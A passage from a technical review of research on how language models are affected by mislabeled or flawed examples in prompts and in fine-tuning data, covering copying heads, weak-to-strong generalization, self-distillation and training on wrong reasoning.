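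They call these "false induction heads", but the score finds heads that copy the labels of similar inputs, whether or not those labels are true, so these heads should copy correct labels too. Gao and Gao, who separated the influence of the examples from that of word meaning, traced this copying in more detail. In the middle layers, about twenty heads store the class of each example's sentence at the label that follows it. Later, about ninety heads compare the new sentence with those stored classes and copy the labels that match. When the researchers made an example's label wrong by replacing its sentence with one from the other class, the odds of the correct answer fell about 18-fold. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect.

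The meaning of the label words also influences the answer, but largely outside these heads. Both influences grow with model size, but in the Qwen3 family the copying grows faster. With swapped word labels, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) was evenly split between the two answers, while the 8-billion-parameter model favored the demonstrated answer by nearly three to one. This could explain why Wei and colleagues saw mainly large models follow flipped labels. But the trend was measured only up to 8 billion parameters, and no model in the studies described here has more than 20 billion.

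Disabling copying heads to make a model more truthful may also damage useful abilities, according to *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). The paper examines how models learn from sums whose answers are all off by one, and it links the heads involved to those of Halawi and colleagues. Similar heads also help with ciphers and with addition in base 8, where 5 + 5 = 12 is correct although it looks like a mistake. The paper also identifies two more groups of heads that help process false examples.

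If ablating a component reduces errors, the component contributes to them, but the result doesn't establish what the component does. Research on induction heads illustrates this. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that removing 1 percent of these heads substantially lowered accuracy on prompts with examples, and presented this as strong evidence for their role. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task. To find function vector heads, they took a head's average output from prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled labels, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

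Many heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, models above one billion parameters lost no more accuracy than they did with random heads removed. The earlier ablations had probably disabled some of both. The five heads in GPT-J may likewise do more than copy labels, and the error must also arise in other ways, since most of the gap remained without them. Halawi and colleagues note that setting a head to zero can also lower performance for an unrelated reason, by putting the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

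Searching for a single responsible head can also miss the mechanism. Gao and Gao found that in Qwen3-4B, removing any one of the copying heads changed the log odds by at most 0.09, but removing twenty together lowered them by 0.74.

### Copying an answer that doesn't match

A model can also reuse an answer from the examples when the new input isn't a good match for theirs. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, studied this with correct examples, so there were no errors to pass on. If a prompt pairs "Dolphin" with 2 and "Beautiful" with 5, the number of vowels in each, a model might answer 2 or 5 for "Octopus" instead of 3. The same tendency could spread a wrong label to inputs quite unlike the one it came with.

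The researchers wrote 400 vowel-counting prompts, each with two examples, to find the neurons (individual units within a layer) responsible for copying. The correct answer never appeared among the examples, so copying always gave a wrong answer. They then applied integrated gradients to 300 of the prompts. This method raises a neuron's weights from zero to their normal values in 20 small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the copied answers relative to the correct one. They pruned the highest-scoring neurons, between 1 and 10 percent of a single layer, by setting their weights to zero. They used the other 100 prompts to choose the layer and the percentage.

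Pruning on this one task improved accuracy on others, such as forming plurals and past tenses. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on a group of these language tasks rose from 16 to 25 percent for GPT-2 Small and from 68 to 73 percent for Llama-3-8B. With four examples, Llama-3-8B improved only from 89 to 90 percent. Pruning the same number of random neurons generally didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning the models on vowel counting. The side effects were mostly small, but Llama-3-8B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose by 12 percent.

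Some of the errors that Ali and colleagues count as copying are probably coincidences. The answers ranged from 1 to 8, so a random wrong guess would match one of two examples about 29 percent of the time. With two examples, half of Llama-3-8B's wrong vowel counts matched an example's answer, as did fewer than 40 percent for some smaller models. The evidence for copying is much stronger with one example, where a random wrong guess would match about 14 percent of the time and 84 percent of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers matched.

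The pruning also left the strongest induction heads at least as influential as before, so the pruned neurons seem to be a separate source of copying. Ali and colleagues didn't test prompts with wrong labels, and pruning might do little to stop the model from copying the label of a mislabeled example that resembles the new input.

### One wrong example among many

In the studies described so far, either many examples were wrong or the model had prior knowledge of the task. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, instead corrupted a single example in tasks that models can't do without examples.

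In operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 9 ? 4 = 13 and the corrupted example 7 ? 2 = 5, and then ask for 6 ? 3. In fake-word inference, an invented word stands for a color. Three examples might translate "zandolex" as purple and one as blue. The four models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and could reason in writing before they answered. With clean examples, most did well and Qwen3-4B was almost perfect, but Llama-3.2-3B scored only 69 to 83 percent on operator induction.

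One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct examples. In operator induction, most of the new errors copied the demonstrator's mistake. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operator 81 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. A model picking at random between the two wrong operators would have followed the corrupted one at most half the time.

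A majority vote would have produced the correct operator despite the corrupted example, and so would a Bayesian learner that allows for slips. If the demonstrator slips 10 percent of the time, each example favors the operator it shows over any other by 18 to 1, as with the three message categories earlier. Three correct examples against one corrupted example favor the correct operator by $18^2$, or 324 to 1. With seven against one, the odds are $18^6$, about 34 million to 1. Jiao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so neither method would have lost any accuracy.

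A Bayesian reasoner could still be misled if its prior gave mistakes very little probability. Because no single operator fits all the examples, it might consider stranger rules, such as a symbol that changes meaning from line to line. But the prompt describes one operator, which makes such rules unlikely. These results are the main reason to doubt that a prompted model reliably filters out mistakes. The model's tolerance for wrong labels in familiar tasks may come more from its prior than from weighing the examples against each other.

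Attention may explain part of this. An attention head's weights sum to one, so it averages over the examples, whereas under Bayes' rule evidence accumulates. One head in Gao and Gao's study gave 18 percent of its attention to matching labels when there were six of them and 19 percent when there were nine, so the extra examples mostly divided a fixed share. This link is only plausible, because operator induction takes more than copying a label.

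The damage also depended on the corrupted example's position in the prompt, although the examples were independent and equally informative. This is further evidence that models weight examples by position, which a vote or the Bayesian learner above would not do. Gao and Gao found a similar effect with correct labels. Reordering the examples left the average result unchanged but shifted the odds by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. The copying heads in their study give more weight to recent labels, while a group of "brake" heads counteracts the latest one. Without the brake heads, the model tended to output the last label.

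### Two rules competing in the late layers

Jiao and colleagues used linear probes to track both operators through the model's layers. In prompts with three correct examples and one corrupted example, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operator, most clearly from the early to the middle layers. The researchers had trained the probes to detect an operator even if only one example in four used it, so the result confirms that these layers contain information about both operators but doesn't show that the model treats them as rival rules.

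Early decoding, which is more informative, showed that neither operator had much probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In Jiao and colleagues' main illustration, the correct operator reached an average probability of 39 percent at the end and the corrupted one 22 percent. That is a lead of only 1.8 to 1, less than the correct operator's 3 to 1 majority among the examples and far less than 324 to 1. With clean examples, the probabilities were 53 percent and zero. These measurements come from a modified prompt that asks for the operator's name directly, so they may not fully describe what happens when a model reasons in writing first.

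They then searched for heads that could cause each stage. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to a particular position and change their output sharply when the example there is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, lose much of their preference for the correct operator when one example is wrong. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top twenty susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with four of the top twenty vulnerability heads, so the late stage may be more general.

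Disabling a few of these heads improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by at most 11.1 percent for vulnerability heads and 10.3 percent for susceptible ones. These gains are relative, so a model at 60 percent accuracy would gain less than 7 points. Jiao and colleagues tried 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads, and 18 of them gave gains below 5 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling five vulnerability heads had no effect, while disabling eight gave the largest gain. Disabling random heads always made performance slightly worse, which suggests that the selected heads play some part.

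Disabling vulnerability heads also made the damage more even across positions, reducing its variance by 12 to 23 percent. But in Qwen3-4B, where the corrupted operator accounted for 81 percent of the new errors, no combination of disabled heads improved accuracy by as much as 2 percent. Unless that model had very little accuracy left to recover, most of the cause must lie in other components or be spread across too many heads for disabling ten to matter.

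## The same flawed examples used for prompting and for training

Most of the experiments described so far test only prompting or only training. A direct comparison puts flawed examples in a model's prompt and, separately, trains the same model on those examples. Few researchers have done this, and most who have also varied something else, such as the number of examples.

### Sixteen examples, from all correct to all wrong

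Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, used the same 16 labeled examples per task for prompting and for fine-tuning. Three of their six classification tasks have two possible labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, and the other three have between three and six. The researchers replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the labels with a randomly chosen wrong one. They scored the models by macro-averaged F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. The largest model was GPT-J, with these averages over the six tasks:

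| Share of labels wrong | GPT-J, trained | GPT-J, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 25% | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 75% | 30.5 | 30.9 |
| 100% | 25.4 | 29.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting is less sensitive to wrong labels than training. For GPT-J, this is true only when every label is wrong, where training loses 19.4 points and prompting loses 17.9. At the lower error rates, prompting loses more. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the closest case to a reviewer who gets four of twenty wrong, prompting loses 5.3 points and training loses 3.6. These gaps are small compared with the reported standard deviations for GPT-J's averages, which are between 8 and 15 points.

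Prompting had a much clearer advantage in the two smaller models, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. With every label wrong, they lost about 18 points when trained on the examples but only 8.5 and 6.5 points when prompted with them. The advantage almost disappears in GPT-J, the largest model, but GPT-J also had a different prompt format, so size may not be the only reason.

Most of the advantage comes from tasks with more than two labels. This table shows the points lost when all labels are wrong instead of correct.

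| | Two labels, trained | Two labels, prompted | Three to six labels, trained | Three to six labels, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 7.5 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 6.4 | 2.9 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J | 8.9 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 19.7 |

On two-label tasks, flawed examples lowered GPT-J's score almost twice as much in prompting as in training. But the score after training had little room to fall, because guessing between two equally common labels gives an F1 of about 50, and GPT-J scored only 47.2 even when trained on correct labels. Sixteen examples were apparently too few for it to learn these tasks.

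The tasks with more labels are more informative. When every label is wrong, no example pairs an input with its right answer, so a learner that fits the examples closely will avoid the right answer. Guessing would give an F1 score of roughly 25. The trained models fell to between 12 and 14, while the prompted models finished between 18 and 24. The trained models therefore seem to have fitted the wrong labels more closely. However, prompted GPT-2 Large scored only 21.9 even with correct labels, so its small drop with wrong labels isn't evidence of robustness. F1 also doesn't measure which wrong answer a model gave, so we can't tell copied errors from confusion using these scores.

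The researchers also tuned the training settings on each dataset, but prompting has no such settings. If they chose those settings using correctly labeled data, training benefited from correct labels that prompting didn't have.

A reviewer who files cancellations under billing also makes the billing label more common and the cancellation label rarer. Wang and colleagues tested unequal label counts separately, with all labels correct. GPT-J scored 14.6 points lower with the most lopsided examples than with the most balanced ones when it was trained on them, and 4.7 points lower when it was prompted with them. Prompting handled rare labels better in this test, but Liu found that a label missing from the prompt can almost disappear from a model's answers.

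### Random errors in ordinary fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests whether fine-tuned models average out random mistakes. It fine-tunes three older models on positive and negative reviews, with up to 40 percent of the labels flipped at random.

| Accuracy (%) | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
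| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The models answered by greedy decoding, which in theory removes all such slips from a clone's output. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the models came fairly close to that ideal, losing between 0.6 and 3.7 points. With 40 percent flipped, they did much worse, and Qwen2 scored 57.7 percent, about what it would score if it made mistakes as often as the labeler. Llama 2 did better with 30 percent flipped than with none, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of the variation.

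Typing or grammar mistakes in up to 40 percent of the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point. This makes sense, because a misspelled review can still have the right label. For the software company, checking the reviewer's labels is therefore more useful than correcting customers' spelling.

In two other tasks, the experimenters replaced correct outputs with random ones from elsewhere in the data. In theory, the correct examples should easily outweigh such scattered errors. In translation, the two larger models lost less than 2.5 points on a standard quality score. But in question answering, as the error rate rose, Llama 2's F1 fell from 85.7 to 79.0 and then 52.2, before recovering to 73.9, so the theory only roughly predicts the results of actual training runs.

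Random replacement is also an easy kind of error for a model to handle. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier finding that the language model BERT tolerates artificial random noise but does much worse with realistic errors, which depend on the input.

### Labels from a weaker model

A weaker model's mistakes depend on the input too, because it tends to fail on hard cases. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used such mistakes to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model (the weak supervisor) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pre-training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

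They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks with two possible labels, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered near zero percent with the weakest supervisors and above 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10 percent.

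With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should reduce the PGR to zero. The students did better partly because their training was short. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, though finding that moment requires correct labels. A comparison between prompting and training can therefore depend on when training stops.

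The students copied some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pre-trained models to fit. They warn that human errors could be easier to copy, because models learn from so much human text.

On seven of the language tasks, the student was also given a prompt with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor. This worked worse than fine-tuning on weak labels for small students, but about as well or better for the largest. Weak labels in the prompt still gave lower accuracy than correct ones, so the errors affected even the largest models.

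This comparison probably favors prompting. Burns and colleagues point out that many of these tasks may have appeared in some form in pre-training, and they suspect that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, we can infer little from the result about tasks that weren't in the pre-training data, such as applying a company's own categories.

The two methods also used very different amounts of data. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) follow Burns and colleagues' procedure in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and train on up to 10,000 weak labels per task. Five examples in a prompt leave a model close to its prior, which tends to be more accurate in a larger model, while thousands of training examples can largely override it. The experiment compares prompting and training as developers use them, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

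Fine-tuning with one change to the loss generally beat both prompting and plain fine-tuning. The change, which Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss, rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. For a two-label task, Lang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the log loss applied to a target probability. $f(x)$ is the student's probability for a label, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives the correct label 30 percent and the student favors it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target becomes 65 percent, so training now supports the correct label instead of the supervisor's mistake. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about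 25 percent to nearly 80.

The method fails if the student's confident answers are wrong. Lang and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student on three sets of questions.

| Accuracy (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
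| Student, selective use of weak labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, at 78.9 percent, it helped.

Lang and colleagues developed the selective method in the table. They train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they use the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The student learns to make this prediction from other datasets with correct labels, so the improvement again relies on added information.

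### Rewriting the labels before training

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) use prompting to clean up training data. They put some of the weak model's examples in the strong model's prompt and have the strong model write new answers to the remaining questions. They then fine-tune the strong model on these new answers instead of the weak model's answers.

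One task used answers from weak models to teach a stronger model to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with examples from weak models in its prompt, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

Their theory builds on Xie and colleagues' account of prompting as inference about a hidden concept, with each concept a linear rule. They prove that if the supervisor's rule is biased, plain fine-tuning keeps an error that more labels can't remove. With rewritten labels, the expected error is at most a constant times

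$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n} + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-m\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of rewritten labels, $d$ the number of input features and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the strong model's answers. The second term covers the risk of inferring the wrong concept. It depends on the prior weight $\alpha_k$ of each wrong concept relative to that of the right one, $k^*$, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of prompt examples $m$. The rate $\rho$ is higher when the supervisor's rule is closer to the right one.

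The proof assumes that the strong model already has the right concept and that the supervisor's bias doesn't resemble any of the model's other concepts. A consistent error can easily violate the second assumption. If "anything that mentions a charge is billing" is one of the rules the model considers, the reviewer's labels may lead the model to adopt that mistaken rule and apply it to every label it rewrites.

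The experiments tested an easier case, because the weak models' factual errors were unrelated to talking like a pirate. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on the weak models' answers substantially lowered the quality of its content, and answers from weaker models lowered it more. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers kept its content scores close to the original level or raised them.

For GPT-4o mini, Somerstep and colleagues compared the method with two others suggested by Burns and colleagues' work. One first trained GPT-3.5 on the weak answers, then trained GPT-4o mini on GPT-3.5's answers. The other approximated the confidence loss by pairing each weak answer with one from the strong model itself. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10. These are the averages over four weak supervisors on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

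| Training data for GPT-4o mini | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten in context | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Answers passed through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak answers plus its own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Only the rewritten answers transferred the style without much of the misinformation. In mathematics, where the errors are in the skill being taught, the rewritten answers improved GPT-3.5, while plain fine-tuning often made it substantially worse. GPT-4o mini gained little even from rewritten answers.

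Somerstep and colleagues also argue for comparing the trained student with the original model, a stricter standard than the PGR, which compares it with its supervisor. A student can beat a poor supervisor and still be worse than it was before training, so a company deciding whether to fine-tune on imperfect labels needs the comparison with the original model.

### Training a model on its own prompted answers

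Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a prompted model as the teacher throughout training. The student is the model with only a question in its prompt. The teacher is the same model with an expert demonstration for that question added. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's at each token. For a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$, the objective is to minimize

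$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\ \big\|\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

so the student learns to answer without the demonstration as the teacher does with it. In practice, they got better results with the two distributions swapped.

The teacher is prompted to write its own response, which discourages word-for-word copying. In a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with the matching demonstration. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats for the prompted model and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Prompting changed the model's behavior about half as much as fine-tuning did, but KL divergence doesn't measure how closely the prompted model followed the demonstration.

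Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy ones to future work. We can't infer much from the perfect score in the tool test about the effect of a flawed demonstration, because each demonstration contained the correct choice. However, one experiment used medical examples with answers but no reasoning. Plain fine-tuning on these taught a reasoning model to leave out some of its reasoning. Its responses shortened from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. Self-distillation mostly avoided this. Responses stayed at 4,180 tokens, and accuracy rose to 43.7 percent.

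An error left in the teacher's prompt can enter the student's weights. Suppose a mislabeled example raises the teacher's probability of "billing" from 6 to 46 percent. A student that matches the teacher exactly will also give "billing" 46 percent, even with no example in its prompt. Deleting the bad example after training won't remove the error from the student. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar effect with wording, where their students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" although they had no text to refer to.

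In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested wrong demonstrations directly. A larger model supplied two solutions to each math training problem, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. They used the same solutions for self-distillation and plain fine-tuning of 4-billion-parameter models.

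| Change in accuracy (points) | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Text problems, fine-tuning | −5.65 | +0.56 |
| Text problems, self-distillation | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| Problems with images, fine-tuning | +2.06 | +0.93 |
| Problems with images, self-distillation | +3.69 | +2.98 |

Wrong solutions made little difference to self-distillation, but on problems with images, they halved the gain from fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning copies more errors. On text problems, however, fine-tuning did worse with correct solutions than with wrong ones, so something besides correctness affected the result.

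Wrong answers were unlikely to do much harm in this design. Replacing only the final answer in a correct solution hardly changed the training signal, because final answers made up 2.3 percent of the tokens in problems with images and 0.7 percent in text problems. In 69 percent of cases, the student reached the length limit before giving an answer. The wrong solutions were also probably close to correct, since the larger model solved every problem at least once. In the customer-message task, the label is the whole answer, so a wrong label would affect the entire training signal.

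Self-distillation may also tolerate errors because students don't learn mainly by matching the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) raises this possibility for on-policy distillation, the broader family of methods in which a teacher scores the student's own text. In its experiments, students improved about equally whether they trained only on texts with noisy teacher signals, only on texts without them, or on both. But the content of the demonstrations did matter in Radevski and colleagues' experiment, where self-distillation from the small model's own correct solutions gained only about one point, much less than from the larger model's solutions, whether those were right or wrong.

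An error in the student's text can also lead even a capable teacher to give bad guidance, as Song and Zheng (2026) stress in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures this with 85 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. As the teacher continued from longer and longer parts of these solutions, its share of correct answers fell from 82 to 29 percent, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 percent. Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors in the same text, the proportion of valid criticisms stayed about the same.

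## Wrong reasoning and buggy code as examples

A label gives a learner only the answer, while a worked solution also shows how to reach it. In one word problem that researchers have used in prompts, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The usual solution finds how many are left by adding 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracting 35 to get 39. This solution has a format (short steps in order, with the answer at the end), a method (add what they had, subtract what they ate) and content (these particular numbers and sums).

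A worked solution can have an error in its format, method or arithmetic. If a problem requires adding 32 and 42, a solution with its steps in the wrong order has a bad format, one that starts by subtracting 32 from 42 has a bad method, and one that adds them to get 76 has a good method but an arithmetic error. A learner could easily reuse the format or method on the next problem, but is unlikely to repeat the arithmetic error because the numbers will be different. Error transmission is harder to measure here than with labels. A reviewer who misunderstands cancellations always labels them "billing", but a bad method gives a different wrong number for each new problem, and an experimenter would have to work out each one. Most of the studies below report only accuracy.

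### Prompts with invalid reasoning

In 2022, models solved many more multi-step problems when the examples in their prompt included a chain of thought, meaning written steps before the answer. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether those steps had to make sense. They rewrote the reasoning in every example so that it no longer led to the answer, but kept the correct answer. For the chocolate problem, they wrote that the sister had 10 more chocolates than Leah, added 35 to get 45, and subtracted an unexplained 6 to reach 39. In other versions, they scrambled the order of the reasoning or replaced it with reasoning about something else.

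They ran these prompts on text-davinci-002 with 800 school-level word problems from a dataset called GSM8K.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that the invalid examples achieved over 80 to 90 percent of the performance of valid ones on their various measures. Those percentages compare raw scores, but the model scored 15.4 percent even without any reasoning in its examples. Measured as improvement over that baseline, the invalid steps gave 73 percent of the benefit of valid ones.

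When the model reached a correct answer after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid. But it copied other flaws. After examples with off-topic reasoning, 15 of the 20 solutions the researchers checked were also off topic, and after examples with sentences in the wrong order, 14 of 20 had sentences in the wrong order. So the model copied the format of the examples, including its flaws, but worked out the method itself. Some of the damage from the off-topic examples may have come from their wrong final answers, such as 21 chocolates instead of 39.

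The same model followed flipped labels in Wei and colleagues' tests. Flipped labels obey a rule, but each invalid solution went wrong in its own way, so the prompt contained no consistent wrong method to learn. The errors therefore resembled slips, even though every example had them. A harder test would repeat one wrong method throughout, such as adding wherever the problem calls for subtraction. Jiao and colleagues came closer to this with their corrupted operators, and in their tests a single wrong example often misled the model.

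The model's prior probably helped as well. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to such tasks, lost little accuracy however the researchers altered the examples. Wang and colleagues note as a drawback that these prompts would have failed to teach the model to write invalid reasoning if someone had wanted it to.

### Correct solutions that make a model worse

Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought without examples, and even good examples can lower their accuracy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five open models high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. For each test question, they chose solutions to the most similar problems. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult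 science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 percent. Two of the models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their drop in accuracy.

The researchers describe two failure modes. In one, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar-looking problem as if it were the same one and copies its steps. In their illustration, the example splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model applies this to a question about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 and concludes that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18. This is true when a number uses each of the eight digits once, so the illustration is stronger evidence that the model copies than that copying leads it to a wrong conclusion.

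The other failure mode is strategy transfer failure, in which the model doesn't pick out the useful idea or applies it wrongly. One example correctly solved a problem by listing every forbidden pair of neighbors. In the new question, about 16 chairs, no three chairs in a row could be occupied, so the model should have listed the forbidden triples. Instead it ruled out any two neighboring occupied chairs. Because correct examples can also do harm, the effect of a flawed solution has to be measured against a correct one, not against a prompt with no example.

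Some of the harm arises when the model writes its final answer with the example still in its context. When the researchers removed the example after the model had reasoned with it but before it answered, accuracy partly recovered but stayed below the accuracy without examples. A longer procedure helped more. The model compares the two problems, writes down which ideas carry over, and then solves the new problem without access to the example's steps. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 34 to 48 percent. The procedure might also stop a model from copying a slip in a flawed example, but the model could still adopt a bad method, because the method is what it extracts from the example.

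### Training on solutions with wrong answers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with fine-tuning in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions to mathematics problems by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. One training set contained only solutions with correct answers, and another of the same size contained only solutions with wrong answers. They also damaged the correct solutions in several ways. Each model's score is its average over four mathematics tests.

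| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| Correct solutions, all digits randomized | 2.7 |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

The wrong solutions gave two thirds of the improvement that the correct ones did. Most of the remaining gap comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy was 30 percent with the wrong solutions and 40 percent with the correct ones. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. Other scores in the study vary by about as much for no clear reason. For example, removing half of the phrases such as "wait" from the training solutions gave a score of 65.9 percent, while removing only a fifth of them gave 62.3.

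Randomizing 70 percent of the digits produces scattered random errors, which a clone can filter out if it can tell from the problem which digit belongs there. A random digit is right one time in ten, so the correct digit still appears 37 percent of the time and each wrong one only 7 percent. When every digit is random, the correct digit appears no more often than any other.

Shuffling or deleting the reasoning steps removed all of the improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long solution, with its checks and changes of direction, matters more than the content of any one step. The 2022 prompting experiment gave a similar result when the steps were reordered, although it used a much weaker model and much shorter examples.

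Wrong solutions by a model can even be better training data than correct solutions by people. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma-2-27B write many solutions to each problem, then sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They trained smaller models on each set and on human solutions to the same kinds of problems. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

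| Accuracy (%) after training on | GSM8K | MATH | Python tasks | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, correct | 29 | 17 | 22 | none available |
| Model solutions, wrong answers | 40 | 19 | 26 | 16 |
| Model solutions, right answers | 38 | 23 | 29 | 36 |

Each figure is the best test score that the model reached during training, which flatters all of them somewhat.

Chandra and colleagues attribute the advantage over human solutions partly to style. A model's solutions resemble what the student would write, and the student's loss at the start of training was lower on the model's wrong solutions (0.58) than on the human ones (0.86). When they had Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions without changing the mathematics, the student's accuracy on MATH rose from 17 to 20 percent.

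However, a familiar style doesn't make up for bad reasoning. The researchers also had Gemma write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. These had about the same starting loss as its other solutions. But training on them alone left the student at 8 percent on MATH, down from 12 percent before training. Mixing one flawed solution with every three good ones gave 18 percent, while the good ones alone gave 23 percent. Correctness also mattered a lot in Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to hit an exact target.

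### Why most of a wrong solution can be right

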